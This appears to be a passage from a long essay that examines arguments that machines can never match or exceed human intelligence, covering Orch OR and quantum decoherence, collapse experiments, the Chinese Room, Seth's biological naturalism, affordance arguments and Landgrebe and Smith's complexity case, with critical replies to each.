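The physicist Lajos Diósi independently arrived at the same estimate of how long a superposition lasts. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, write it as

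τ = ħ / E, where E = (G/2) ∫∫ δρ(r) δρ(r′) / |r − r′| d³r d³r′.

Here τ is the collapse time, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and G is Newton's gravitational constant. The term δρ(r) is the difference in mass density at point r between the two arrangements, and the double integral sums the contributions from every pair of points. The result, E, is the gravitational self-energy of that difference. Some physicists use a different numerical factor in front. The more mass the superposition displaces, the larger E is and the sooner the collapse.

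Orch OR's defenders use the formula to calculate how much of the brain has to take part. Hagan and colleagues calculate that a superposition of 10⁹ tubulins, from about a thousand neurons, would collapse after half a second. According to Ma and Wang, Hameroff and Penrose first chose a collapse time of 25 milliseconds, which requires 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, to match a 40-hertz brain rhythm associated with consciousness. Since 2014 they have also considered 10⁻⁷ seconds. The superposition then has to survive for much less time but must include about 10¹⁵ tubulins, one ten-thousandth of those in the brain.

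### Whether superpositions could last long enough

Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, gives the example of a tiny grain in water, in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. The first water molecule to hit the grain carries away information about its position, which for all practical purposes ends the superposition.

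Tegmark first calculated how long a neuron could stay in a superposition of firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions enter a neuron when it fires, so in the superposition each ion would be both inside and outside the membrane, in positions roughly 10 nanometres apart. If N is the number of ions and Λ is the rate at which each one collides with other particles, the superposition lasts about 1/(NΛ). A single ion goes about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds between collisions, so with a million ions the superposition lasts only about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

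For microtubules, he considered a kink travelling along the cylinder's pattern of electric charge. He calculated that if the kink were in two places at once, the electrical influence of a single nearby ion would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

Hagan and colleagues agree that neurons are not in superpositions of firing and not firing, but say that Orch OR never required them to be. They object that Tegmark's travelling kink is not part of the theory either. In his formula, the coherence time is inversely proportional to the distance between the superposed positions. He took this distance to be at least the 24-nanometre width of a microtubule, but in Orch OR it is about the width of an atomic nucleus, roughly ten million times smaller. After correcting for this, and for tubulin's electrical properties and the surrounding fluid, they calculate a coherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴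 seconds. They add that a gel of the protein actin might surround bundles of microtubules and keep disturbances further away, which would extend the time to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds.

| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Neuron in superposition loses coherence (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Microtubule loses coherence (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ |
| Microtubule loses coherence (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
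| The same, inside actin gel (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Collapse in Orch OR, later version (Ma and Wang) | 10⁻⁷ |
| Collapse in Orch OR, original version (Ma and Wang) | 2.5 × 10⁻² |
| Neuron fires (Tegmark) | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| Speech, thought and movement (Tegmark) | 10⁻² to 1 |

The revised coherence times would be long enough for the later version of the theory and, with the gel, perhaps for the original. But Hagan and colleagues calculated them by modifying Tegmark's equation, which they consider unsound because it makes coherence times shorter as the temperature falls, the reverse of what physicists observe. They acknowledge that their own version does the same. Their criticism therefore weakens Tegmark's estimate for microtubules without giving any reason to trust theirs.

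Tegmark has another objection that doesn't depend on the details of microtubules. Even a well-protected quantum system would have to communicate with neurons to affect thought, and neurons decohere so fast that the contact would destroy its superposition. Defenders of Orch OR answer that the gel forms while the quantum computation runs, then liquefies to let the result out. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, dispute parts of both calculations but conclude that collapse by gravity in the brain is incompatible with decoherence.

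Some quantum theories of mind do not need long-lived superpositions. *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), a reply to Tegmark with the same title as his paper, describes a theory in which decoherence plays a constructive role. This theory relies on different effects from those used in quantum computers.

### The search for radiation from collapse

Physicists have tested Diósi's version of gravity-related collapse outside the brain. Diósi gave an equation for how collapse happens, which Penrose had not done. In Diósi's version, a random disturbance constantly jostles all matter, which makes charged particles give off faint radiation. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues looked for this radiation at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock overhead blocks nearly all cosmic rays (*Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, 2021).

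They ran a shielded germanium detector for about 62 days. In the range of energies they analysed, it recorded 576 events, against 506 expected from background radiation. The prediction from Diósi's equation depends on R₀, the length over which each particle's mass is spread. (If particles were points, their self-energy would be infinite and collapse would be instantaneous.) Penrose had suggested using the natural quantum spread of an atomic nucleus, which in the germanium crystal is about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. The expected signal is proportional to 1/R₀³, so with Penrose's value and the constant that Curceanu and colleagues give for the detector, there should have been roughly 140,000 extra events. To be consistent with the data, R₀ must be at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about eleven times larger than Penrose's value. XENONnT, a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon, has since raised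 the minimum to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

These results rule out the combination of Diósi's equation with Penrose's choice of length. Curceanu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original experiment, stress that the results don't rule out Penrose's collapse time, because his argument alone predicts no radiation. Finding the radiation would not have helped the impossibility argument either, because collapse in Diósi's equation is random and a computer with a source of random numbers can simulate it.

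### Microtubules and anaesthesia

If consciousness depends on quantum states in microtubules, anaesthetics might work by disrupting them, and a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay the effect. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, tested this on eight male rats. They repeatedly gave each rat the anaesthetic isoflurane and timed how long the rat took to lose the ability to turn itself upright when placed on its back. After several sessions they injected the rats with epothilone B, which stabilises microtubules, and continued the tests for up to 22 days. The researchers who timed the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

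The rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex after the drug, a large difference of 1.9 standard deviations, and seven of the eight were slower. But every session with the drug came after the sessions without it, so the rats might have built up tolerance to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues' most cautious estimate is that tolerance could explain about 40 of the 69 seconds, although the trend behind this estimate was not statistically significant. When they excluded eight outlying measurements, the 95% confidence interval for the delay was 13 to 43 seconds, and a 40-second tolerance effect could account for most or all of that.

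Ma and Wang report that a 2025 study in mice, using different drugs that act on microtubules, broadly replicated the finding. That makes it more likely that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia. They could do so without any unusual physics, since they transport materials inside neurons. Khan and colleagues grant that their result may fit classical theories. Experiments of this kind can at most identify a target of anaesthetics.

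Other researchers have looked directly for quantum effects in microtubules. In one experiment, described in *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, energy absorbed from light travelled 6.6 nanometres through microtubules. The distance fell to 5.6 nanometres with the anaesthetic etomidate and to 5.8 with isoflurane, another anaesthetic. Wiest and Puniani (2025), in *Conscious active inference II*, give most weight to superradiance, a collective emission of light that researchers have detected in microtubules at room temperature. They call its detection decisive evidence that microtubules can support collective quantum effects.

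These experiments count against the idea that warm tissue rules out all quantum effects. But they involved light-excited electrons in microtubules outside a living brain, whereas Orch OR needs whole proteins to be in superposition across thousands of neurons. Ma and Wang put the duration of one such excited state at about 10⁻⁸ seconds, a tenth of what even the later version of the theory requires.

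The evidence from whole brains is weaker. In 2022 Christian Kerskens and David López-Pérez reported a signal in brain scans that rose and fell with the heartbeat, and interpreted it as a sign of quantum entanglement, a correlation between particles that classical physics cannot explain. A critic replied that blood flow and the pulsing of the brain could produce similar signals, and as of April 2026 Ma and Wang knew of no independent replication. The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed that the brain stores quantum information in the spins of phosphorus nuclei. One prediction was that calcium atoms with and without nuclear spin would affect anaesthesia differently, but an experiment in mice found no significant difference. If either idea were confirmed, it would show that the brain uses quantum effects, but a computer could still simulate them.

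### The missing non-computable law

None of these experiments tests the claim that matters most for the impossibility argument, which is that the outcomes of collapse follow a non-computable law. Penrose's formula gives the time at which a superposition collapses, but not which arrangement of matter results. He has not proposed an equation that determines the outcome, so experimenters have no particular non-computable function to look for.

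Such a law would also be hard to confirm. Any experiment yields a finite list of outcomes, and for any finite list there is a computer program that prints it. Physicists could be confident that the outcomes were non-computable only if they had a well-supported theory that implied it. The law would have to be useful for thinking as well. An endless series of fair coin tosses is almost certain to be non-computable, yet consulting it would not help a mathematician recognise true statements. Orch OR would have to explain why the outcomes in microtubules tend to favour correct conclusions.

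Even if such a law exists, it would limit only what computers can do. In Orch OR, gravity collapses superpositions in all matter, living or not, and the brain organises this process. The theory does not rule out an artificial device that does the same. Engineers would first have to learn how microtubules organise the process, which might be very difficult, but they could use microtubules in the device, since laboratories already study them outside cells.

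## The argument that only living or conscious beings can be intelligent

Penrose and Hameroff think that computers lack a physical process found in neurons. Other critics think that computers lack a mind or a living body, and that this puts human-level intelligence out of their reach. Their arguments share a form:

1. Superintelligence requires some feature X, such as a soul, understanding, consciousness or goals of one's own.
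2. No computer can have X.
3. So no computer can be superintelligent.

Most of the debate is about the second premise. But superintelligence depends on what a system can do, so the first premise is true only if a system without X would perform worse.

### Dualism

In 1637 René Descartes used dualism, the view that minds are not physical, to argue that machines have limited abilities. He could imagine a machine that spoke words, or cried out when someone touched it, but not one that gave a sensible answer to whatever people said. He also thought a machine might do some things better than people but would fail at others. It would need a special arrangement of parts for each kind of action, whereas reason works in any situation. He concluded that reason belongs to a soul that matter cannot produce.

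Machines have since done what Descartes thought they could not. A language model gives a relevant reply to almost anything a person types, and a computer changes tasks by loading another program. A dualist can say the replies don't come from reason, but Descartes's test was whether a machine could give them at all.

As Chalmers observed, dualism counts against superintelligent AI only if the non-physical mind affects behaviour in ways that no machine could reproduce. If such a mind affects behaviour, some neurons must fire when physical causes alone would not have made them fire, and no neuroscientist has found such a case. If the mind's effects followed a pattern, a program might imitate them. A computer might even have a non-physical mind itself. Turing answered the theological objection by saying that an omnipotent God could give a machine a soul. The dualism Chalmers favours sets no limit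 on machines either, because he thinks a machine organised like a brain would be conscious too.

### The Chinese Room

Searle rejected dualism, but he also denied that a computer understands anything just because it runs the right program. His argument, published in 1980, is a thought experiment:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters. A rule book in English tells him which characters to pass out when others come in. It identifies them only by their shapes.
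2. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes out answers.
3. The rules are so good that his answers look like those of a native speaker.
4. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
5. He has done everything that a computer does when it runs a program, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system. The whole system, including the rule book and the paper he works on, might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics respond that the process in his head might understand Chinese without his being aware of it, so his own lack of understanding doesn't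 show that the system has none.

Supporters of the robot reply say the characters mean nothing to the system because nothing connects them to the world. They would put the computer inside a robot with cameras and arms, so that it could link the character for "apple" to apples. Searle answers that the cameras would only send him more symbols, and that the symbols he sent out would move the arms without his knowing it. He adds that supporters of the reply give up the claim he was attacking, since they accept that a program needs something more before it can understand.

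Whether or not Searle's argument succeeds, it does not rule out superintelligence. Searle grants in the third step that the room answers as well as a native speaker, and he gives no reason why a better rule book could not make it answer better than any human expert. In his view, such a room would outperform people without understanding anything.

Searle's own theory is biological naturalism. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, an essay against AGI, explains that on this theory understanding and consciousness are higher-level features of the brain's activity, just as digestion is a higher-level feature of the stomach's. Searle thinks that specific biological processes produce these features and that a program does not supply those processes. He accepts that brains are machines and that an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think.

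### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle also compared simulated thought to a simulated storm, which does not make anything wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth generalizes this point in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), arguing that a simulation of a thing is guaranteed to be a real instance of it only if computation is sufficient for that thing. Storms and digestion do not meet this condition because they are partly defined by materials such as water and food.

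Some simulations do what the things they simulate do. A reader commenting on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really adds, and that people can play games on a simulated Atari console. If someone enters 7 + 5 into a simulated calculator, it gives 12, which is as useful as the same answer from a plastic calculator.

A simulated storm gets nothing wet, but a computer that simulates adding two numbers really does add them. These comparisons don't settle whether consciousness is more like the storm or the sum, but capability is closer to the sum. A proof, a diagnosis or a legal argument is good because of its content, which is the same whether it comes from a brain or from a simulation of one. A proof found by a simulated mathematician is therefore still a proof. Physical work also requires a body, so a simulated surgeon cannot operate on anyone, but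 engineers could use the simulation's output to control robotic arms.

Seth agrees that intelligence is about doing, and that an accurate enough simulation of an intelligent process may therefore count as intelligent. He notes that computers do play chess, even if they don't understand the game as humans do. Whether computers can simulate brains accurately enough is a separate question about the complexity of brains.

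### Seth's case that consciousness depends on life

Seth argues that only living things, though perhaps not all of them, can be conscious, a view he calls "biological naturalism". He counts a system as conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. He doesn't claim to have proved that conscious artefacts are impossible.

In the first part, Seth challenges the assumption that the right computations would produce consciousness in any suitable material. In one argument for that assumption, surgeons replace a person's neurons, one at a time, with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, so it would be strange if their consciousness faded. Seth doubts that anyone could make such parts. Neurons use nitric oxide, which passes freely through cell membranes, so the silicon parts would have to detect it in an unworkable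 number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to prevent harmful chemicals from building up, which makes it hard to separate their signalling from the work of staying alive.

The second part links consciousness to staying alive. According to the theory of predictive processing, the brain continually guesses what is causing its sensory signals and uses its errors to improve its guesses. Some of these guesses are about the inside of the body and help keep it healthy. Seth thinks conscious experience consists of such guesses.

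He then connects them to the free energy principle, a theory of how living things persist. An organism can survive only in a narrow range of states, so it has to avoid states that are very improbable for it. The surprise of a sensory signal s is −ln p(s), which is large when the probability p(s) is small. The organism cannot measure its surprise directly, but it can reduce a related quantity, the free energy:

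F = −ln p(s) + D.

Here D measures the gap between the organism's guess about the causes of the signal and the best guess its model of the world allows. D is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise, and keeping F low keeps surprise low. Seth suggests that living things reduce free energy at every level, from a cell's metabolism to conscious perception. Cells, unlike computers, continually rebuild themselves, a property called autopoiesis. Seth acknowledges that researchers still dispute the larger claims made for the free energy principle.

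Some commentators accept his conclusion but not this argument for it. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes a biological view of consciousness but denies that organisms act in order to reduce surprise. A male funnel-web spider can spend decades in his den with few surprises, but he has to leave it to mate. Corals release eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether the timing was good, so better timing cannot make their future sensations more predictable. Godfrey-Smith concludes that prediction serves action.

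Johannes Kleiner objects in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that few of the features Seth discusses are unique to life. Engineers already use predictive processing to build AI systems, and some experimental chips run continuously in time, as neurons do. A theory that ties consciousness to such features may imply that future machines are conscious. If its supporters avoid this by choosing whatever features machines still lack, they will have to revise the theory each time engineers build one of those features into a machine.

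Kleiner's solution is to define biological naturalism as the claim that no formal description captures what makes organisms conscious. If that claim is true, and engineers need a formal description of whatever they build, they could not make a machine conscious by design. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and calls it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what conscious things can be made of.

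Even if Seth is right and all these critics are wrong, his conclusion is about consciousness, and he considers it plausible that the laws of nature allow intelligence without it. He also raises the possibility that computers could never adequately simulate some of the brain processes behind intelligence, which would make some forms of intelligence distinctively biological. Even then, a machine might get the same results by a different process.

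### Affordances and relevance

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that not being alive does limit what a machine can do. Their argument is about affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to an agent with goals. A step affords climbing, and a locked door prevents entry. The argument runs:

1. General intelligence requires the ability to find and use new affordances.
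2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use cannot be deduced from another. An engine block makes a good paperweight, and its corners can crack coconuts, but knowing the first fact does not tell anyone the second.
3. An algorithm can work only with the categories and rules that its designers gave it, explicitly or implicitly.
4. So an algorithm cannot discover a new affordance.
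5. So no algorithm can have general intelligence.

They think organisms can do this because they maintain themselves. An organism's parts produce and repair one another, and the organism dies if this stops. It therefore has needs, and things in its environment can be good or bad for it. These needs give it goals, and the goals determine what is relevant. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), Jaeger also argues that living systems can set their own goals because they make themselves. In a 2024 paper, he and four colleagues added that an organism must turn an ill-defined situation into a definite problem before it can apply any rules to it, and that no algorithm can fully capture this ability.

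The fourth step does not follow from the second and third. A keyboard has a fixed set of keys, but nobody can list everything that people will type on it. A robot with a fixed set of movements and sensors can likewise combine them in ways its designers never considered. Human bodies also have a fixed set of muscles. Nobody can list the uses of an engine block in advance, but that does not show that no program could find those uses.

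Roli and colleagues consider a robot that is trying to open a coconut. The robot might hit an engine block by chance and discover that the block is hard and sharp. But it would not know that this was useful, or that it was getting closer to its goal, so its success would depend on luck. This is a fair description of a robot that knows nothing, but a robot that has learned what hard objects do to shells has a reason to try the engine block first. Roli and colleagues would say that the discovery was already implicit in what the robot had learned. By that standard, a person who cracks a coconut on an engine block has not discovered anything either.

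They use the same reply for Avida, a computer simulation in which digital "organisms" evolve. Some become parasites on others, which can surprise observers, but Roli and colleagues say that the rules of the simulation already allowed for this. The reply is harder to apply to physical objects. Seth describes an experiment in which Adrian Thompson configured electronic chips with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varied the circuits and kept those that worked. Some of the resulting circuits depended on where their components lay in relation to the chip's power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. The algorithm made use of these physical properties even though its designer had not represented them in it.

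AI agents based on language models also improvise. When a coding agent has to use an unfamiliar program, it can read the documentation, try a command, interpret the error message and change its plan. It may write a small tool or use an existing one in an unusual way. Such agents still make mistakes that a competent person would avoid, but the argument's conclusion is that no algorithm can improvise at all.

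Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI system's inputs determine everything it does, so none of its actions come from its own internal history. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that a language model does have such a history, stored in the numbers it learned in training and in the text it is working on. Two models with different training can respond differently to the same question.

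The claim about goals is more defensible. Thompson decided what his circuits should do, and developers decide what to reward when they train a model. Roli and colleagues count choosing and adjusting one's own goals as part of general intelligence. But a system can outperform people at tasks that someone else has chosen, just as a lawyer can be skilled at arguing a case that her client decided to bring.

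Roli and colleagues' conclusion is also narrower than it first appears. They allow that people may build powerful AI with "quite impressive and general abilities". They compare the remaining gap to Gödel's theorem, which rarely matters in ordinary mathematics, and add that people can always extend a formal model to include a behaviour it missed. Like Lucas's argument, theirs could be sound even if machines outperformed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

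### From lacking a mind to performing worse

Chess programs beat every human player, and hardly anyone thinks that they are conscious or understand the game. So a system's lack of consciousness does not by itself imply that it cannot outperform humans. The argument also depends on the premise that some intellectual tasks require consciousness or understanding.

Searle and Seth do not claim that a lack of consciousness would limit what computers can do. Turing denied that anyone had to explain consciousness before deciding whether a machine could pass his test. Roli and colleagues argue from agency, and they say that an organism can make choices in their sense without being conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, describes a version of biological naturalism in which computers cannot achieve some kind of functional or behavioural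 sophistication that consciousness requires. He does not find it entirely convincing. Even if it were correct, it would not show that a lack of consciousness limits what computers can do, because it starts from such a limit and concludes that they are not conscious.

*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* does draw the inference. Its example is Google's Gemini model, which in August 2025 repeatedly produced messages that sounded like despair when it got stuck on problems. The essay argues that a conscious system might have recognised and admitted that it could not solve the problem, and that awareness of one's own ignorance is a key part of human intelligence.

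But a program could admit failure without being conscious. It could stop after ten unsuccessful attempts, or decline to answer when it estimates a low probability that its answer is right. The essay also relies on Gemini's account of what went wrong. If Gemini has no awareness of what it knows, that account is weak evidence about its inner workings.

A better argument for the missing premise starts from evolution. Consciousness probably has some drawbacks for an animal, so it may have spread because it helped animals do things they could not otherwise do. Seth accepts that consciousness may be useful or even necessary for some forms of intelligence. However, a task that animals use consciousness for may be possible without it, just as aeroplanes can fly without flapping their wings as birds do.

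To establish that consciousness is necessary for intelligence, a critic would have to identify a task and show that no unconscious process could do it. If a computer later did that task, the critic would have to accept either that the task did not require consciousness or that the computer was conscious, and either conclusion would defeat the argument.

### Machines made of living tissue

If intelligence requires biology, computers could not be superintelligent, but artefacts made of living cells might be. Roli and colleagues say that their argument applies only to AI based on Turing machines, and suggest that engineers could overcome the limits of such AI by building robots or computing devices from biological cells. Seth thinks that a conscious artefact would probably have to be alive in some sense, but not necessarily carbon-based.

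Biologists have already made simple machines of this kind. Seth describes xenobots, which are clusters of frog cells, and anthrobots, which are clusters of human cells. Some anthrobots can move, although they are made of windpipe cells, which normally stay in place. Other researchers have connected networks of living neurons to computers. The cells in these devices come from existing organisms, and Seth notes that nobody has yet created a self-maintaining cell from scratch. But a superintelligence made from modified human neurons would still be artificial, and the claim that intelligence requires living cells gives no reason to think engineered tissue could not surpass a human brain.

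## The argument that brains are too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, who trained in medicine and biochemistry and founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that no computer will ever match the brain. They accept that the brain is an ordinary physical system, with no soul and no exotic physics, but argue that engineers would need a mathematical model of it and that nobody can obtain one. They think no machine will reach even the general cognitive level of a crow. They kept the core argument in the second edition (2025) and defended it in response to the progress of language models in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

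### The steps of the argument

Slightly simplified, the argument in the book runs:

1. The only way to build AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. So nobody can build AGI.

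"Complex" is a technical term here. A complex system is the opposite of a "logic system", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. Even a very complicated computer program is a logic system. In a 2023 review of the book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon lists the seven features by which Landgrebe and Smith recognise a complex system. Its parts and boundaries change over time. It has different kinds of parts, which interact in different ways. All four fundamental forces are at work in it. It is non-ergodic, a property explained below. A supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium. Its relation to its surroundings keeps changing. It is chaotic, so tiny differences in its starting state can have large effects later. The weather and the stock market are standard examples of complex systems.

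Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who hold that complex systems obey the laws of physics. Unlike Penrose, whose argument needs a non-computable process in the brain, they do not claim that a brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew them. They argue that people lack the right equations, the values to put into them and the starting state, and that faster computers would not supply any of these. In their view, a computer can only run the models people give it, and for complex systems those models will always be partial. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they liken the best a machine could do to a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather.

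### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

In the 2026 paper they give the third step a mathematical basis. A process X(t) is ergodic if its average over time along one history equals its average over all possible histories:

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

The left side is the average over a single history as it gets longer, and the right side is the average across all the histories the process could have. In an idealised bottle of still water, for example, a single molecule eventually spends equal time in all parts of the bottle that are the same size. Watching it for long enough would therefore give the same information as a snapshot of all the molecules. A process is non-ergodic if the two averages differ, or if the average over time never converges.

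Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble devised by Ole Peters. In each round a gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

which suggests growth of 5% a round. But in a long series of rounds about half are wins and half are losses, so the typical factor per round is

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5%. Suppose the gambler starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds. The average over all possible histories is about £13,150, but a gambler with 50 wins and 50 losses ends up with about 52 pence. A few extremely lucky histories account for the high average.

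The example shows that an average over many people can be a bad guide to what will happen to one of them. But a program can still model this non-ergodic process, because three numbers (1.5, 0.6 and the probability of one half) describe it completely. A program that has them can calculate the chance of every outcome and advise the gambler how much to stake. If she stakes only a quarter of her wealth each time, the factors become 1.125 and 0.9, and her typical factor rises to about 1.006, a small gain. A program without the three numbers could estimate them by watching the game.

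Some non-ergodic processes are easy to predict. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin with two heads and a coin with two tails, then tosses it forever. Averaged across all possible histories, half the tosses are heads, but in any one history all of them are heads or all are tails. The process is therefore non-ergodic, yet after a single toss an observer can predict the rest with certainty. Tosses of an ordinary fair coin are ergodic, but nobody can predict them.

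Landgrebe and Smith answer that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. This may be true, but if the lack of recurrent patterns is what makes a system impossible to model, they would then need separate evidence that human thought lacks them. Human behaviour has many such patterns. People follow rules of grammar, answer questions when asked, and solve similar problems in similar ways. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models produce mostly correct syntax, which those models learned from patterns in text.

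### From a changing world to unlearnable behaviour

The 2026 paper connects non-ergodicity to machine learning. A developer trains a model f on n examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct output yᵢ, by adjusting f to reduce its average error:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how wrong an answer is. The developer hopes that a low average error on the examples means a low expected error on new cases. The usual mathematical guarantees of this assume that new cases come from the same probability distribution as the training data. When they come from a different one, there is a distribution shift. According to Landgrebe and Smith, human beings and their environment are non-ergodic, so there will always be a shift, and excellent results in training guarantee nothing about later performance.

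But a model without a guarantee may still perform well. A shift can change the inputs without changing the pattern the model learned. In the gamble, players' wealth drifts further from its starting values, so a program trained on the first 50 rounds will later receive amounts that were not in its training data. Each round still multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, and a program that has learned this rule will still get the odds right.

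In other cases a shift ruins a model. A spam filter can fail when senders invent new tricks, because the features it learned no longer distinguish spam from ordinary mail. The damage depends on what has changed and what the model has learned, and developers can often repair it by training on newer examples. Non-ergodicity alone therefore does not prove that no machine could ever learn to behave intelligently. Landgrebe and Smith would also have to show that every useful pattern in human life changes too fast or too thoroughly for any learning method to keep up.

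People face the same difficulty. A doctor's experience with old diseases doesn't guarantee that she will treat a new one correctly. If the world changed so much that the past was no guide, she would have no basis for choosing a treatment either.

### How people cope

Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that intelligence is this ability. If they are right, people can do something that no system trained on past data can do.

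Yet the brain comes to a new situation prepared by hundreds of millions of years of evolution and, in an adult, decades of experience. In an earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith describe how infants already see the world as made up of lasting objects of different kinds, linked by cause and effect. Someone who faces a kitchen fire for the first time already knows a lot about most of its elements, such as fire, water and doors.

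Simon asks what it means for people to cope with complex systems. It is not obvious that individuals cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and their best tools for coping with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If flawed models are good enough for coping, a machine doesn't need better ones. If they aren't, people can't cope either, and a machine could match people without coping.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport makes the related point that every model leaves things out, and that a mind that tried to take account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act. He also objects that Landgrebe and Smith expect self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides, which human drivers don't have either. He would instead compare the number of serious accidents the cars have with the number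 people have.

Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith demand a perfect emulation of the brain, but they deny this. As Simon explains, they call a model adequate if its predictions are accurate enough for the task at hand. Yet if the task is to hold a conversation or find a proof, the test of the system is how well it does that, which we can measure without comparing its inner workings with a brain's.

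### What a neural network can represent

Some of their opponents appeal to a theorem about neural networks. A simple network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the results, passes each sum through a fixed curve σ and combines the outputs. It has the form

g(x) = C σ(Ax + b),

where A, b and C contain the adjustable numbers. Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and let ε be any margin of error, however small. By the universal approximation theorem, if σ is not a polynomial, some network of this form stays within ε of f for every input in that range. If intelligent behaviour is such a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can approximate it.

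Landgrebe and Smith make three objections:

- The theorem shows that suitable numbers exist, but not that training on a finite amount of data will find them.
- It covers a fixed, bounded range of inputs, whereas the range of situations in the real world is open and keeps changing.
- It assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, and non-ergodicity puts this in doubt.

The first objection is correct, so the theorem cannot show that anyone will succeed in building AGI. The second is also a fair reading of the theorem, although a network may work outside the range the theorem covers.

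The third is weaker. What a person says next depends on what has happened before, so the same question can get different answers on different days. But a model can take the past as input, as a chatbot does when it receives the earlier messages in a conversation along with the latest one. This also weakens an objection from their 2019 paper, that dialogue is hard to model because the next step depends on more than the current state. If the brain obeys physical laws, as they believe, those laws connect its state and surroundings to what it does next, or at least to the probabilities of what it might do. A model would then have something stable to approximate, even if nobody knows how to find it.

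### What physics allows and what people can know

The other theoretical reply is that a universal computer could simulate a brain, as the physical Church-Turing thesis implies. Landgrebe and Smith respond that the thesis is an unproven conjecture and that physics offers very incomplete models of nature. They add that a simulation would have to start from the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has equations for all of this or could measure the starting state.

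That is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but emulation in Chalmers's sense only has to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. Brains constantly replace their molecules while people go on thinking, so the exact state of each particle is unlikely to matter.

They also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. This is true, but a human brain also has only one history, and people can be intelligent without predicting anyone's future.

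### Impossible, or impossible so far

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith claim that the necessary model is mathematically impossible, and they give the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility. Rapaport replies that they offer no proof about complex systems comparable to the one for the halting problem. He thinks they show at most that no currently known method can model such systems.

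Some of their own statements are closer to his view. In the 2019 paper they say that a model of human dialogue is beyond current mathematics. In 2026 they say that the relevant models are unobtainable in practice, and that they do not think the human mind can create the required mathematics. These are claims about what people can discover, which need a different kind of evidence than a theorem does.

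The book is pessimistic about new mathematics because the discovery would have to be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and because the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that it would never happen. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and points out that early humans could not have imagined calculus, though their descendants invented it. Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, which would violate the conservation of energy, but they name no law that a good model of a brain would violate.

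Rapaport also objects to how they use the word "complex". They write that people cannot model complex systems well enough to make the predictions that reliable technology needs. If this is part of the definition of "complex", the third step of their argument is true by definition, and the fourth step, that the brain is complex, already assumes that nobody can model it. If they define complex systems only by the seven features, the fourth step is more plausible, but the third needs a proof. Simon thinks even the fourth step is uncertain, because researchers disagree about how much chaos there is in a healthy brain.

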